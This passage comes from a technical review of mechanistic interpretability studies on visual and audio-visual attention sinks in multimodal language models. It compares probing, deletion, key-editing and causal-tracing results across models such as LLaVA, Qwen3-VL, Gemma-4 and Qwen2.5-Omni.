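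### Scaling the keys in each layer

To see whether the model uses the information, Choi and colleagues changed how strongly text tokens attend to each group. In one layer at a time, they multiplied the keys of encoder-born sinks by a number s and the keys of all other image tokens by 1 − s. This scales the attention scores by the same factors:

$$
\text{score}_{ij} = g_j\,\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad g_j = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } j \text{ is an encoder-born sink}\\ 1-s & \text{for other image tokens.}\end{cases}
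$$

They tried eleven values of s, from 0 to 1, in each of the 32 layers, and measured accuracy on ten kinds of question from two benchmarks, MMStar and CVBench. For fine-grained perception, the best setting improved accuracy by 2.1 to 6.5 points, depending on the layers, and generally gave the sinks less attention. Accuracy on reasoning tasks was better with more attention to the sinks in 26 of the 32 layers. The gain on logical reasoning peaked at 7.1 points in layers 4 to 7 and became a slight loss in the second half of the network. Every setting lowered accuracy on coarse perception, such as recognising the type of scene.

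Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks help with tasks that depend on the whole scene and hinder those that depend on detail. The coarse-perception result fits this only loosely. If sinks that form in the encoder supply a summary of the scene, increasing attention to them should help most with coarse-perception questions.

One reason may be that the sweep never includes the unaltered model. At the midpoint, the keys of all image tokens are half their normal length, and at each end either the sinks or the other image tokens have scores of zero. Every setting therefore changes the balance between image and text as well as between the two groups of image tokens. A score of zero also doesn't remove a token, because softmax still gives it some weight.

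MMStar's questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The unaltered model scored close to that or lower in three categories, with 24.7% on fine-grained perception, 27.7% on logical reasoning and 17.2% on science and technology. The sweep found its largest gain, 12 points, in science and technology, but raising 17.2% to 29% mostly brings the model up to the level of guessing. The model most clearly understood the images in coarse perception, where it scored 63.9%, and nothing in the sweep raised that score. The gains are also inflated because each figure for a block of four layers is the best of 44 trials, picked using the same questions it is reported on. When Choi and colleagues repeated the sweep at seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which scores 61.9% on MMStar against 33.3% for the older model, the gains were no more than about 3 points.

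Some of the gains don't have this problem. On CVBench questions about which of two objects is nearer, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 67.0% to as much as 73.2%. The sweep is reasonable evidence that the balance of attention affects answers and that the best balance differs between tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the sinks as a summary of the scene. Giving decoder-born sinks a separate coefficient added only 0.2 points on average. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the two types of sink holding similar information, but the gain would also be small if the model made little use of decoder-born sinks. They then trained a small gate that sets the scaling for each input.

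### The case that the sinks are empty

Fan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They averaged the encoder-born sinks in each of 1,000 images and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between images was above 0.99. For decoder-born sinks, it was above 0.95 when the tokens entered the language model, before any massive activation had formed. They reasoned that a vector that is nearly the same for a kitchen and a beach cannot describe either scene.

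They also compared the tokens with the language model's word vectors. The nearest match was the word fragment "igh" for an encoder-born sink and "jav" for a decoder-born sink, neither of which relates to the pictures. Consistent with this, they report that the language model gives little attention to encoder-born sinks.

Deleting the tokens gave the most direct evidence. LLaVA averaged 52.8 over twelve benchmarks without encoder-born sinks, compared with 52.7 for the full model. Deleting both types of sink also gave 52.8. Scores on particular tasks also changed little: general questions stayed at 58.7, reading text rose from 36.9 to 37.2, and locating objects fell from 54.0 to 53.8.

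### Which findings can be true together

The probe and deletion results are compatible because a probe tests whether information is present in a sink, while a deletion tests whether the model needs that copy of it. If forty patches show parts of a cat and one sink contains the summary "cat", the model can still answer correctly without the sink.

The two-projector experiment supports this reading. Luo and colleagues gave that model only the non-sinks, which amounts to deleting encoder-born sinks as they define them. Compared with using all tokens, the model lost 2.9 points on algebra, 1.6 on geometry and 1.0 on MMMU, and scored slightly higher on object position and code reasoning. So removing the sinks did little damage even in a model trained to make better use of them. It is therefore unlikely that Fan and colleagues found deletion harmless only because of how they picked the tokens.

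High similarity between images is also compatible with informative sinks. Suppose that each sink vector is a part u shared by all images plus a part e specific to its own image. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to u and to one another, the similarity between two images is

$$
\cos = \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2} .
$$

A similarity of 0.99 then allows the specific part to be about a tenth as long as the shared part, and 0.95 allows almost a quarter. The projector equation suggests that the shared part arises because the spike always multiplies the same column of the matrix, whatever the image. Cosine similarity mostly reflects this shared part, but a linear probe can ignore it because a constant component doesn't help distinguish images. The similarity figures show that most of each vector is generic, but the probes are good evidence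 that the rest carries information.

The word tests can also be reconciled. Fan and colleagues looked for the word nearest to the token at the language model's input, where the shared part dominates. Luo and colleagues first passed the token through every layer, which may have brought out the specific part.

Findings conflict on whether LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to encoder-born sinks. Luo and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both measured high attention to them, while Fan and colleagues found that the model largely disregards them. The most likely explanation is that the teams studied different tokens. Choi and colleagues identified sinks in CLIP's second-to-last layer, from which LLaVA takes its image tokens. Fan and colleagues selected tokens with a length above 75 in the last layer, where Luo and colleagues observed that the sinks stand out less. High attention is the better-supported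 finding because two teams measured it using different detection rules, but nobody has settled the matter by applying all three rules to the same images.

The evidence supports the view that encoder-born sinks hold a coarse summary of the scene, and that LLaVA-1.5-7B can usually get the same information elsewhere. The broadest claims on each side conflict with this evidence as well as with each other. Fan and colleagues describe sinks as having no image-specific meaning, which the probes contradict. Luo and colleagues describe encoder-born sinks as playing a crucial role, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that deleting them barely reduces performance.

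The case for using decoder-born sinks is weaker. The CLEVR probes found scene information in them, but blocking them, deleting them and scaling them separately made little difference. Zhang and colleagues selected visual sinks purely by the attention they receive, and found that in four models these tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention block's output. Sinks can therefore hold scene information in their hidden states but pass on very little of it.

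Whether a sink passes on information may depend on the model. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes idle sinks, whose value vectors are very small, from broadcasting sinks, whose values are as large as those of ordinary content, and finds both kinds among the registers of vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues found visual sinks with full-sized values in the Gemma-4 models, where editing the sinks' keys did change the output. The evidence that sinks are generic may not apply to newer models, since Fan and colleagues found clusters of near-identical tokens in LLaVA but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

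## Visual sinks as image tokens that imitate the text sink

The rules used to find sinks in LLaVA-1.5 start from an internal magnitude, such as the value in one dimension or the length of a patch vector. Zhang and colleagues instead started from the tokens that receive the most attention, then looked for an internal property they share. They found that a visual sink's key points in almost the same direction as the text sink's key, so a query that scores highly against one also scores highly against the other.

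### Ten models, seven with strong sinks

Their main test images come from V-star, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking the object in question. In a given layer, let a_j be the attention that image token j receives from the question, averaged over heads and question tokens. The token's share of the attention on the image is

$$
r_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}} .
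$$

Token j is a visual sink if its share of attention, r_j, is at least 100 times the even share of 1/n, where n is the number of image tokens. The token must also lie outside the object's box, so that strong attention to the object itself doesn't count. To check whether the sinks depend on the question, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a generic prompt. Of the tokens that were sinks under either prompt, 73% to 92% were sinks under both.

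A model counted as sink-bearing if its sinks held more than 15% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest, excluding the first quarter of the network.

| Model | Language model | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Visual sinks per image | Their share of the attention on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 74% | 3.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 69% | 4.9 | 73% |
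| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 75% | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 65% | 1.5 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 77% | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 62% | 0.4 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 49% | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 10% | 4.4 | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 21% | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 22% | 2.6 | 81% |

Seven of the ten models pass. The 15% threshold is arbitrary, and Qwen3-VL-2B rises above it on the larger images of HR-Bench, another fine-detail benchmark, where its sinks hold 17% to 20%.

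The factor of 100 matters more, because an even share shrinks as the number of image tokens grows. A V-star image gives Qwen3-VL about 3,300 tokens, so a sink needs only 3% of the attention on the image. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so a sink there would need 17%. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most-attended image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B typically gets about 7%. Most of the sinks that Kang and colleagues described would therefore not meet this definition, and findings about the sinks in these ten models may not apply to those in LLaVA.

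### How much the language model decides

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models. Sinks receive 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang and colleagues take this difference as the clearest sign that the language model determines whether a model has visual sinks. This comparison alone cannot establish that, because the models' training also differed.

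In a broader test, Ngnawé and colleagues searched 25 vision-language models for image tokens that gain a massive activation inside the language model. They applied the absolute-activation rule to 300 photographs per model and found such tokens in ten of the models. Five models appear in both studies, and the results match for all five. Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B have the tokens, and Qwen3-VL-2B does not. When several vision-language models were built on the same language model, either all of them had the tokens or none did.

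The language model makes these massive activations possible, but training on images determines how often image tokens produce them. Of the three models built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B produced a massive activation on 12.7% of the photographs, InternVL3.5-8B on 61.7% and Molmo2-8B on all of them. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried two rules for predicting the outcome from the language model alone. Both predicted that InternVL3-14B would have image tokens with massive activations, but it had none on any of 300 images. In another case, training on images removed the massive activations. When given the image tokens that LLaVA-OneVision-7B receives, the original Qwen2-7B produced them on 85% of images, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which is built on Qwen2-7B, produced none.

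One study found 3.9 sinks per image in Qwen3-VL-8B, while the other found none on most images. Zhang and colleagues used much larger images and a detection rule based on attention. Nobody has yet separated the effect of image size from that of the detection rule.

### The direction of the key

If image tokens become sinks in the same way as the text sink, whose key acts as a bias, their keys should resemble the text sink's key. To measure the resemblance, Zhang and colleagues first subtract the average image key, which removes any component that all image keys share:

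$$
\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar k\rVert} ,
$$

where k_j is the key of image token j, k_t is the text sink's key and k̄ is the mean image key. This centered cosine is 1 when the two keys depart from the average image key in the same direction, and near 0 when their departures are unrelated. In models where every layer attends to the full input, the sinks' median value is 0.95 to 1.00. In Gemma-4 it is 0.56 to 0.87. Ordinary image tokens, including those on the object in question, are close to 0.

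They compared it with five other ways of telling sinks from other image tokens. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sink image token, given here as a percentage. Random guessing would give 50. The last column covers the four models with sinks other than Gemma-4.

| Feature used to find sinks | Mean AUC, seven models | Lowest AUC, seven models | Lowest AUC without Gemma-4 |
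|---|---|---|---|
| Centered cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Plain cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Long hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 | 99 |
| Scores that vary little between question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 | 69 |
| Short key | 77.4 | 49.0 | 72 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 | 100 |

The centered cosine separates the sinks best because of Gemma-4. In the other four models, a long hidden state or a short value vector separates them about as well, although other tokens in Pixtral-12B have longer hidden states than its sink. This agreement makes sense because tokens with massive activations have nearly identical keys after the root-mean-square norm. Gemma-4's sinks have hidden states within a factor of two of the typical length, so they must resemble the text sink for some other reason. The comparison doesn't test the relative-activation rule,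 which uses the ratio in a sink dimension rather than the length of the whole hidden state.

The result in Gemma-4 is also weaker than it seems from an AUC of 99. With about a thousand image tokens and three or four sinks, a detector can reach 99 while ranking several ordinary tokens above every sink. When the centered cosine is used to pick as many tokens as an image has sinks, 95% to 100% of the picked tokens are sinks in the four full-attention models, but only 61% are in Gemma-4-12B, 18% in Gemma-4-E4B and 7% in Gemma-4-E2B. The two smaller Gemma-4 models also reuse keys from an earlier layer, so the keys tested in them are not specific to the layer where the sinks peak.

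### Removing the direction and writing it in

This correlation is strong but could be a by-product of something else, so Zhang and colleagues edited keys directly. They made the edits at the layer where sinks peak, on 20 V-star images, in the four full-attention models that have sinks.

Removing the text sink's direction from the visual sinks' keys cut the sinks' share of the attention on the image from 68% to zero in Qwen3-VL-8B, from 75% to zero in Qwen3-VL-4B and from 36% to zero in InternVL3.5-8B. Removing a random direction changed these shares by at most two percentage points. In Pixtral-12B, the share only halved, from 49% to 25%, because Pixtral's image keys as a group point away from the text sink, so a key with no component along that direction still matches the queries better than its neighbours do. When Zhang and colleagues instead set the component to the median for image keys,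 the share in Pixtral also fell to zero.

They also tried to create sinks by replacing the keys of eight randomly chosen image tokens with the text sink's key. These tokens had received almost no attention before, but afterwards they received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%. This shows that copying the text sink's whole key is enough to make a sink, but not that copying its direction alone is enough.

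The edit that Zhang and colleagues recommend applies in every layer. It selects image tokens whose centered cosine exceeds 0.5, and leaves the layer alone if more than 2% of image tokens qualify. For each selected token, with û as the text sink's key scaled to unit length,

$$
k_j\leftarrow k_j-\left(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname{median}_{j'}\,(k_{j'}\cdot\hat u)\right)\hat u .
$$

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the text sink's key is (4, 0), so û is (1, 0), and an image has three tokens: a wall patch, a cup patch and a table patch. The query is (1, 0.5). The example leaves out the division by √d_k and the 2% limit, which no image with three tokens could meet.

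| Token | Key | Centered cosine | Weight before | Key after the edit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | (4, 0) | – | 0.615 | (4, 0) | 0.969 |
| Wall patch | (3, 1) | 0.97 | 0.373 | (−1, 1) | 0.011 |
| Cup patch | (−1, 2) | −0.86 | 0.011 | (−1, 2) | 0.018 |
| Table patch | (−2, 0) | −0.76 | 0.002 | (−2, 0) | 0.002 |

The average image key is (0, 1), and only the wall patch passes the gate. The three keys have components 3, −1 and −2 along û, so the median is −1. The edit changes the wall patch's first entry from 3 to −1 and leaves its second entry the same. The wall patch's score drops from 3.5 to −0.5, and its weight falls to almost zero. The cup patch gains very little weight, but it now has the highest weight of the three image tokens.

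### Where the attention goes, and what changes in the answer

The same thing happens in the real models. In the four full-attention models with sinks, the edit raised the text sink's share of the question's attention by 0.10 to 0.21, while attention on the object the question asks about stayed about the same. After the edit, the most-attended image token falls on that object much more often, which makes the cleaned attention map a better guide for cropping the image.

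Zhang and colleagues describe the sinks' attention as borrowed from the text sink. Softmax accounts for much of this. If a token with weight m is removed, every remaining weight is divided by 1 − m, so the token with the largest weight gains the most. The result is good evidence that visual sinks do not take attention away from the object, but weaker evidence of a special exchange between the two kinds of sink, because most of the weight lost by any other token would also go to the text sink.

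The answers barely changed. Accuracy on V-star changed by at most three points, and the edited and unedited models gave the same answer on 94% to 99% of questions. The KL divergence between their predictions for the first answer token was between 0.001 and 0.004 nats, where zero means the predictions are identical. It stayed at a few thousandths of a nat throughout reasoning chains of up to 192 tokens in the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested this way.

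This is because, in these models, a visual sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and points in roughly the same direction as the text sink's, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8. Moving attention weight from a visual sink to the text sink therefore replaces one small vector with a similar one.

The edit can lower accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, lost 7 points on V-star and 13 to 14 on HR-Bench. In its second layer, the gate selected tokens that were not sinks, and moving their keys to the median created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times an even share of attention. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the network brought V-star accuracy back to within normal run-to-run variation of the unedited model.

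Both benchmarks ask about small details, so they are unlikely to reveal the loss of a summary of the whole scene, which Luo and colleagues attribute to encoder-born sinks. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a slightly wider range of tasks with a different intervention. They stopped the massive activation from forming on image tokens, and in eight of ten models 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Scores on open questions and captions also changed very little. The two exceptions were Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, where the wording of many captions changed.

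### Gemma-4, where the text sink is out of reach

Most layers of the Gemma-4 models use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of tokens before it. At the models' largest image setting, about 1,080 image tokens lie between the opening text and the question, so question tokens in these layers cannot attend to the text sink. Gemma-4 has strong visual sinks in these same layers. In the few layers with full attention, question tokens can attend to the text sink, and no single image token stands out.

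Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the image sinks stand in for the missing text sink. They tested this by shrinking the image to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The opening text's share of the question's attention rose from zero to 37–49%, while the image's share fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. The strongest image token lost at least two thirds of its attention. These results fit the explanation, but the attention was spread across the opening text, with little going to the text sink itself. Shrinking the image also made it coarser, which could also have affected the result.

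Unlike a text sink, Gemma-4's sinks also contribute substantially to the attention block's output. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and the norm of their combined contribution equals or slightly exceeds that of the whole output, because the other contributions partly cancel it. Removing their contribution leaves an output that points in a very different direction, with a cosine of 0.02 to 0.67 to the original. The measurements so far don't establish whether the sinks supply the same vector for every image, like a learned constant, or pass on information about the particular image.

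The key edit is a poor test of this. In Gemma-4-12B, it lowered the largest single-token share only from 15% to 13%, yet it changed the predictions far more than in the other models. The KL divergence was 0.53 on V-star. On HR-Bench, it was 0.002 at one image size and 0.085 at the other, and Zhang and colleagues did not trace the reason for the gap.

### How a patch comes to resemble the text sink

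For models in which the sinks carry massive activations, Ngnawé and colleagues partly explain why one patch becomes a sink and its neighbour does not. As with the text sink, a feed-forward block writes the large value into a hidden state that points in a particular direction. In nine of the ten models they studied whose image tokens have massive activations, this happens in a later block for image tokens than for text. In models built on Qwen3-8B, the text sink's massive activation appears at block 6 of 36 and the image tokens' at block 16. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that sinks in models built on Qwen3 start near half depth and last until the second-to-last layer. Sinks therefore do not always start as early as they do in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where they appear at layer 2.

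Between those two blocks, an image token that will become a visual sink typically gives 51% to 79% of its attention to the text sink. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked this attention, the massive activation failed to appear on 75% to 100% of the images that normally had one. The text sink's value vector is small, so a token that attends mostly to it keeps its hidden state nearly unchanged. With the text sink blocked, the token attended instead to image tokens whose value vectors were 1.9 to 6.5 times as long, and these overwrote its state before it reached the later block. A visual sink therefore depends on the text sink to form, which is stronger evidence of a link between them than the return of attention after an edit.

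The candidates stand out before the language model begins. For image token i, let m be the average of all the other image tokens. The token's shared part is its length along that average,

$$
p_i=\frac{x_i\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert} .
$$

In nine of the models, the token that later gained the massive activation was among the 10% of tokens with the smallest shared part on 43% to 97% of images, against 10% by chance. Once the size of a token's shared part is known, whether the token lies in the background adds little. Ngnawé and colleagues then scaled the tokens in one quarter of the image down to a tenth of their size, which also reduces their shared part. In six models, the massive activation moved into that quarter on 33% to 79% of images, compared with 9% to 19% without the scaling. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B it did not move there, so size and shared part do not explain every case.

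Which image token becomes a sink is also easy to change. Deliberately changing each pixel by at most one step out of 255 could create or remove a massive activation in nine of the ten models, while 93% to 100% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same. A sink that changes this easily probably doesn't mark anything important in the picture.

Encoder-born sinks seem to be a different phenomenon. In Molmo2-8B, the encoder and projector pass the language model three image tokens that already have massive activations, at the same positions in every image. But all the attention sinks that Ngnawé and colleagues found in the model formed on other tokens, which gained their massive activations later. This fits Fan and colleagues' disputed finding that LLaVA's language model gives encoder-born sinks little attention.

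Pixtral-12B can have an attention sink without a massive activation. Ngnawé and colleagues prevented the massive activation on all 200 test questions, and the sink remained on every one. In the eight other models that had attention sinks on these questions, the same intervention removed every sink, although some massive activations remained in four of them. Pixtral and Gemma-4 are good reasons to define visual sinks by their attention and keys, and to treat massive activations as one common way of producing them.

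### Decay with distance

Another account starts from the way models encode position. Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query at position i and a key at position j is then

$$
\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m \lVert q^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k^{(m)}\rVert\cos\left((i-j)\,\theta_m+\varphi_m\right),
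$$

where m runs over the pairs, θ_m is the speed at which pair m rotates, and φ_m is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. If the φ_m are all near zero, the cosines add up when the tokens are close together and fall out of step as the distance grows, so the score tends to decay.

Vision-language models usually read an image row by row, which puts the bottom right corner closest to the question. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) argues that rotary decay weakens the link between the question and the more distant rows, and *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) attributes uneven use of the image to the same cause. *C^2ROPE* (2026), which studies models that reason about 3D scenes, reports that attention gathers on a few tokens at the lower right. According to Ngnawé and colleagues' summary, Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind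 the key edit, attribute visual sinks to rotary decay over the image together with massive activations.

Decay with distance alone would make attention rise gradually towards the end of the image. It would not explain why one patch receives a thousand times an even share while the patches beside it receive almost nothing, or why that patch changes from image to image. The text sink gets the most attention even though it is further from the question than any image token. Gu and colleagues proved that if a model with rotary encoding is given the same token repeatedly, the weight on each copy shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, provided the queries and keys have bounded length. The sink's own vector must therefore differ from those of other tokens.

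Position does matter in some cases. Pixtral's sink is in the second cell of the last row on 96% of images, which no explanation based on patch content would predict. Even after the key edit, the most-attended image token in late layers falls on the image border several times more often than chance. *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio, 2025) found that the form of position encoding in language models influences which type of sink pattern develops. The evidence suggests that position affects which tokens become sinks and how strong they are, but not that it creates them.

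### Models designed to avoid sinks

If visual sinks imitate the text sink, a model without a text sink should have no visual sinks, or at least none of this kind. Gated attention, which lets a head switch itself off, makes such models possible. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models with these gates on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no attention sink in them.

No published study appears to have measured visual sinks in a vision-language model built on a gated language model. Ngnawé and colleagues compared only language models with a massive activation on a text token, and all ten models that Zhang and colleagues studied have a text sink. The closest evidence comes from *Let ViT Speak* (2026), which describes GenLIP, a vision encoder trained to generate text from images. GenLIP uses a single transformer to process the image and then the text, and without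 gates it develops sinks much like a language model's. Adding gates made attention less concentrated and improved the visual features, but the paper describes the sinks as weaker, not as gone.

Gemma-4 makes the outcome hard to predict. Its strongest visual sinks form in exactly those layers where the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink, so removing the text sink from a model could shift attention onto image tokens. A gate might prevent this by letting heads switch off. But the large contribution of visual sinks in Gemma-4 suggests that some of them do more than absorb surplus attention, in which case a gated model might develop them anyway.

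## Audio-visual models: sinks reported to vary by layer and to hold information from the other modality

The models discussed so far take in a still image. An audio-visual model takes in a video with its soundtrack and often needs both, for instance to work out which of three people on screen is speaking. A vision encoder turns the frames into video tokens, and an audio encoder turns the sound into audio tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio-visual model, the language model receives the video tokens for a short stretch of the clip, then the audio tokens for the same stretch, and repeats this for each stretch before receiving the question. Under the causal mask, audio tokens can therefore take in information from the frames, and video tokens can take in information from earlier sound.

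Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, examined which video tokens hold audio information and which audio tokens hold visual information. They concluded that sinks hold most of this cross-modal information. They also reported that sinks in these models vary considerably from layer to layer.

### Sink counts that rise with depth

To identify sinks, Jung and colleagues used the relative-activation rule that Kang and colleagues designed for vision-language models. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B they raised the threshold from 20 to 25, so a single sink dimension must hold at least 17.4% of a token's squared length, up from 11.2%. Even with this stricter threshold, the number of sinks, averaged over 100 clips, varied widely between layers and rose sharply in the deep ones, where a large fraction of all tokens counted as sinks.

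They describe this as a change in which tokens are sinks, and contrast it with the finding that visual sinks in vision-language models appear early and persist. But their published layer-by-layer evidence is only a count of sinks, which would also rise if every early sink persisted and others joined it. The growth may also come from the detector, since *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* finds that the ratio rule flags too many tokens in these models.

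Jung and colleagues suggest that the variation occurs because the model combines sound and picture in stages through its layers. They did not test this directly, but some of their later measurements are relevant to it.

### Global sinks

To run experiments across all layers at once, they needed a single set of sinks per clip. They therefore counted the layers in which the rule flags each token:

$$
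s_j=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[\phi(x_j^{\,l-1})\ge\tau\right],
$$

where φ is the relative-activation score, τ is the threshold and L is the number of layers. They ranked the tokens by this count and kept the top 1/N of the whole input, with N set to 2, 3 or 4. They call the tokens they kept global sinks.

An invented example with eight tokens and six layers shows how this works.

| Token | Layers that flag it | Number of layers | Global sink at N = 4 | Global sink at N = 2 |
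|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1–6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Video 1 | 6 | 1 | No | No |
| Video 2 | 2–6 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Audio 1 | 4–6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Video 3 | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| Video 4 | 5–6 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Audio 2 | 6 | 1 | No | No |
| "sound" | None | 0 | No | No |

The rule finds one sink in layer 1 and six in layer 6. Ranking removes Video 3, which was a sink in only one layer, but Video 4 becomes a global sink at N = 2 after the rule flagged it in only two of the six layers. The method always keeps the same fraction of tokens, so a token only has to rank above the others. If tokens usually stay flagged once they cross the threshold, the ranking mostly reflects how early they cross it.

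In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 603 of the 1,440 video tokens in a typical clip count as sinks when N = 2, and 256 still do when N = 4. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about ten visual sinks among its 576 image tokens. Six hundred tokens cannot each receive a large share of attention, because splitting all of it equally would give each one 0.17%, about what Luo and colleagues measured for an ordinary image token in LLaVA. The selection method also doesn't use attention, so a global sink is better understood as a token that has a large value in a sink dimension in more layers than most tokens do.

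### Tracing sound into the video tokens

To find out what these tokens hold, Jung and colleagues used causal tracing, a technique from research on text models. They needed clips in which one modality decides the answer, so they took videos from VGGSound, a set of short videos labelled by sound, and asked the model to choose the best description of each from 20 options. A clip is audio-dominant if the model gives the same answer with sound alone as with sound and picture together, but a different answer with the picture alone. Video-dominant clips are the reverse. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 349 clips were audio-dominant and 548 were video-dominant.

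Suppose a clip of someone coughing is audio-dominant, and the picture alone looks like hiccups. The model then processes the clip three times.

1. In the clean run, it receives sound and picture and answers "coughing".
2. In the corrupted run, it receives silence in place of the sound and answers "hiccups".
3. In the restored run, the sound is still missing, but the experimenters overwrite the hidden states of some video tokens with those from the clean run, in every layer.

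If "coughing" becomes more likely in the restored run, the copied video tokens must hold information about the sound, because nothing else in that run has access to it. For a set of tokens S, the effect is

$$
\mathrm{IE}(S)=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),
$$

where o is the answer from the clean run. The results below give this difference in percentage points.

The copying has to happen at the input to each attention block, where the model computes the keys and values that text tokens attend to. Jung and colleagues checked this by restoring the audio tokens themselves in audio-dominant clips. Copying at the input raised the probability of the right answer by 63.72 points, while copying just after the attention block raised it by only 3.01.

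### How much the global sinks restore

They compared global sinks with an equal number of random video tokens and with object tokens, which they located with an image segmentation model. For video-dominant clips they did the same with audio tokens, using a sound event detector to find when the object makes a noise. The table gives the effects for audio-dominant clips at N = 2.

| Model | All video tokens | Global sinks | Object tokens | Random tokens |
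|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 9.61 | 6.24 | 5.04 | 4.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.83 | 6.99 | 3.53 | 4.05 |
| video-SALMONN-o1-7B | 35.55 | 25.33 | 16.22 | 20.43 |
| video-SALMONN2+-7B | 6.45 | 4.79 | 3.78 | 4.21 |
| video-SALMONN2+-3B | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.09 |

Global sinks recover more of the effect than random tokens in all five models, but the margin varies. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a random 42% of the video tokens recovered 44% of the full effect, as expected if the information were spread evenly. The same number of sinks recovered 65%, so sinks hold about one and a half times their share, and much of the information about the sound is in other tokens. The 3-billion-parameter version gives much stronger evidence that sinks hold this information. In that model, 243 sinks, or 17% of the video tokens, recovered 5.50 of the 7.83 points, while 243 random tokens recovered 1.87. In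 video-SALMONN2+-7B, sinks recovered only slightly more than random tokens.

The sinks' advantage over object tokens also depends on how the sound is removed. Jung and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, replacing the audio encoder's output with its average instead of silencing the input. Object tokens then restored 4.1 points, sinks 3.6 and random tokens 3.3. They also restored tokens one at a time on 100 clips and found that 71% of the most influential 5% were sinks or object tokens. That is little more than the two groups' share of all video tokens, which would be about two thirds if the 603 sinks and 613 object tokens overlapped only by chance.

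Restoring every video token gave 9.61 points, compared with 63.72 for the audio tokens. Most of the sound information that determines the answer therefore seems to reach the text directly from the audio tokens, and the video tokens hold a weaker copy.

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, examined the same question in captions. They split the score a model gives each word before softmax into contributions from the positions that attention reads. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, video positions supplied 21% of the score for words that describe a sound, such as "crying", and audio positions only 8%. Cascone and colleagues warn that interleaved tokens may carry information from the other modality, so some of the 21% could come from sound. Jung and colleagues' experiments make this plausible. But when the sound and picture came from different events, audio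 positions contributed more than video positions to words for the event heard in most of the nine models tested, which is consistent with audio tokens being the main source for those words.

### Cross-modal and unimodal sinks

Jung and colleagues then divided the global sinks by where their attention comes from. For sink i in layer l, they computed

$$
\mathrm{MDS}_i^l=\frac{\bar A_{\text{video},i}^l-\bar A_{\text{audio},i}^l}{\bar A_{\text{video},i}^l+\bar A_{\text{audio},i}^l},
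$$

where the two averages are the attention that the sink receives from video tokens and from audio tokens. The score is 1 if all the attention comes from video and −1 if it all comes from audio. They averaged it over layers, ranked the video sinks, and split them into equal halves. The half with more attention from audio tokens they called cross-modal sinks, and the other half unimodal sinks. They split the audio sinks in the same way.

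| Model | Sound held in video tokens: cross-modal | Sound held in video tokens: unimodal | Picture held in audio tokens: cross-modal | Picture held in audio tokens: unimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.58 | 0.65 | 3.03 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 6.57 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
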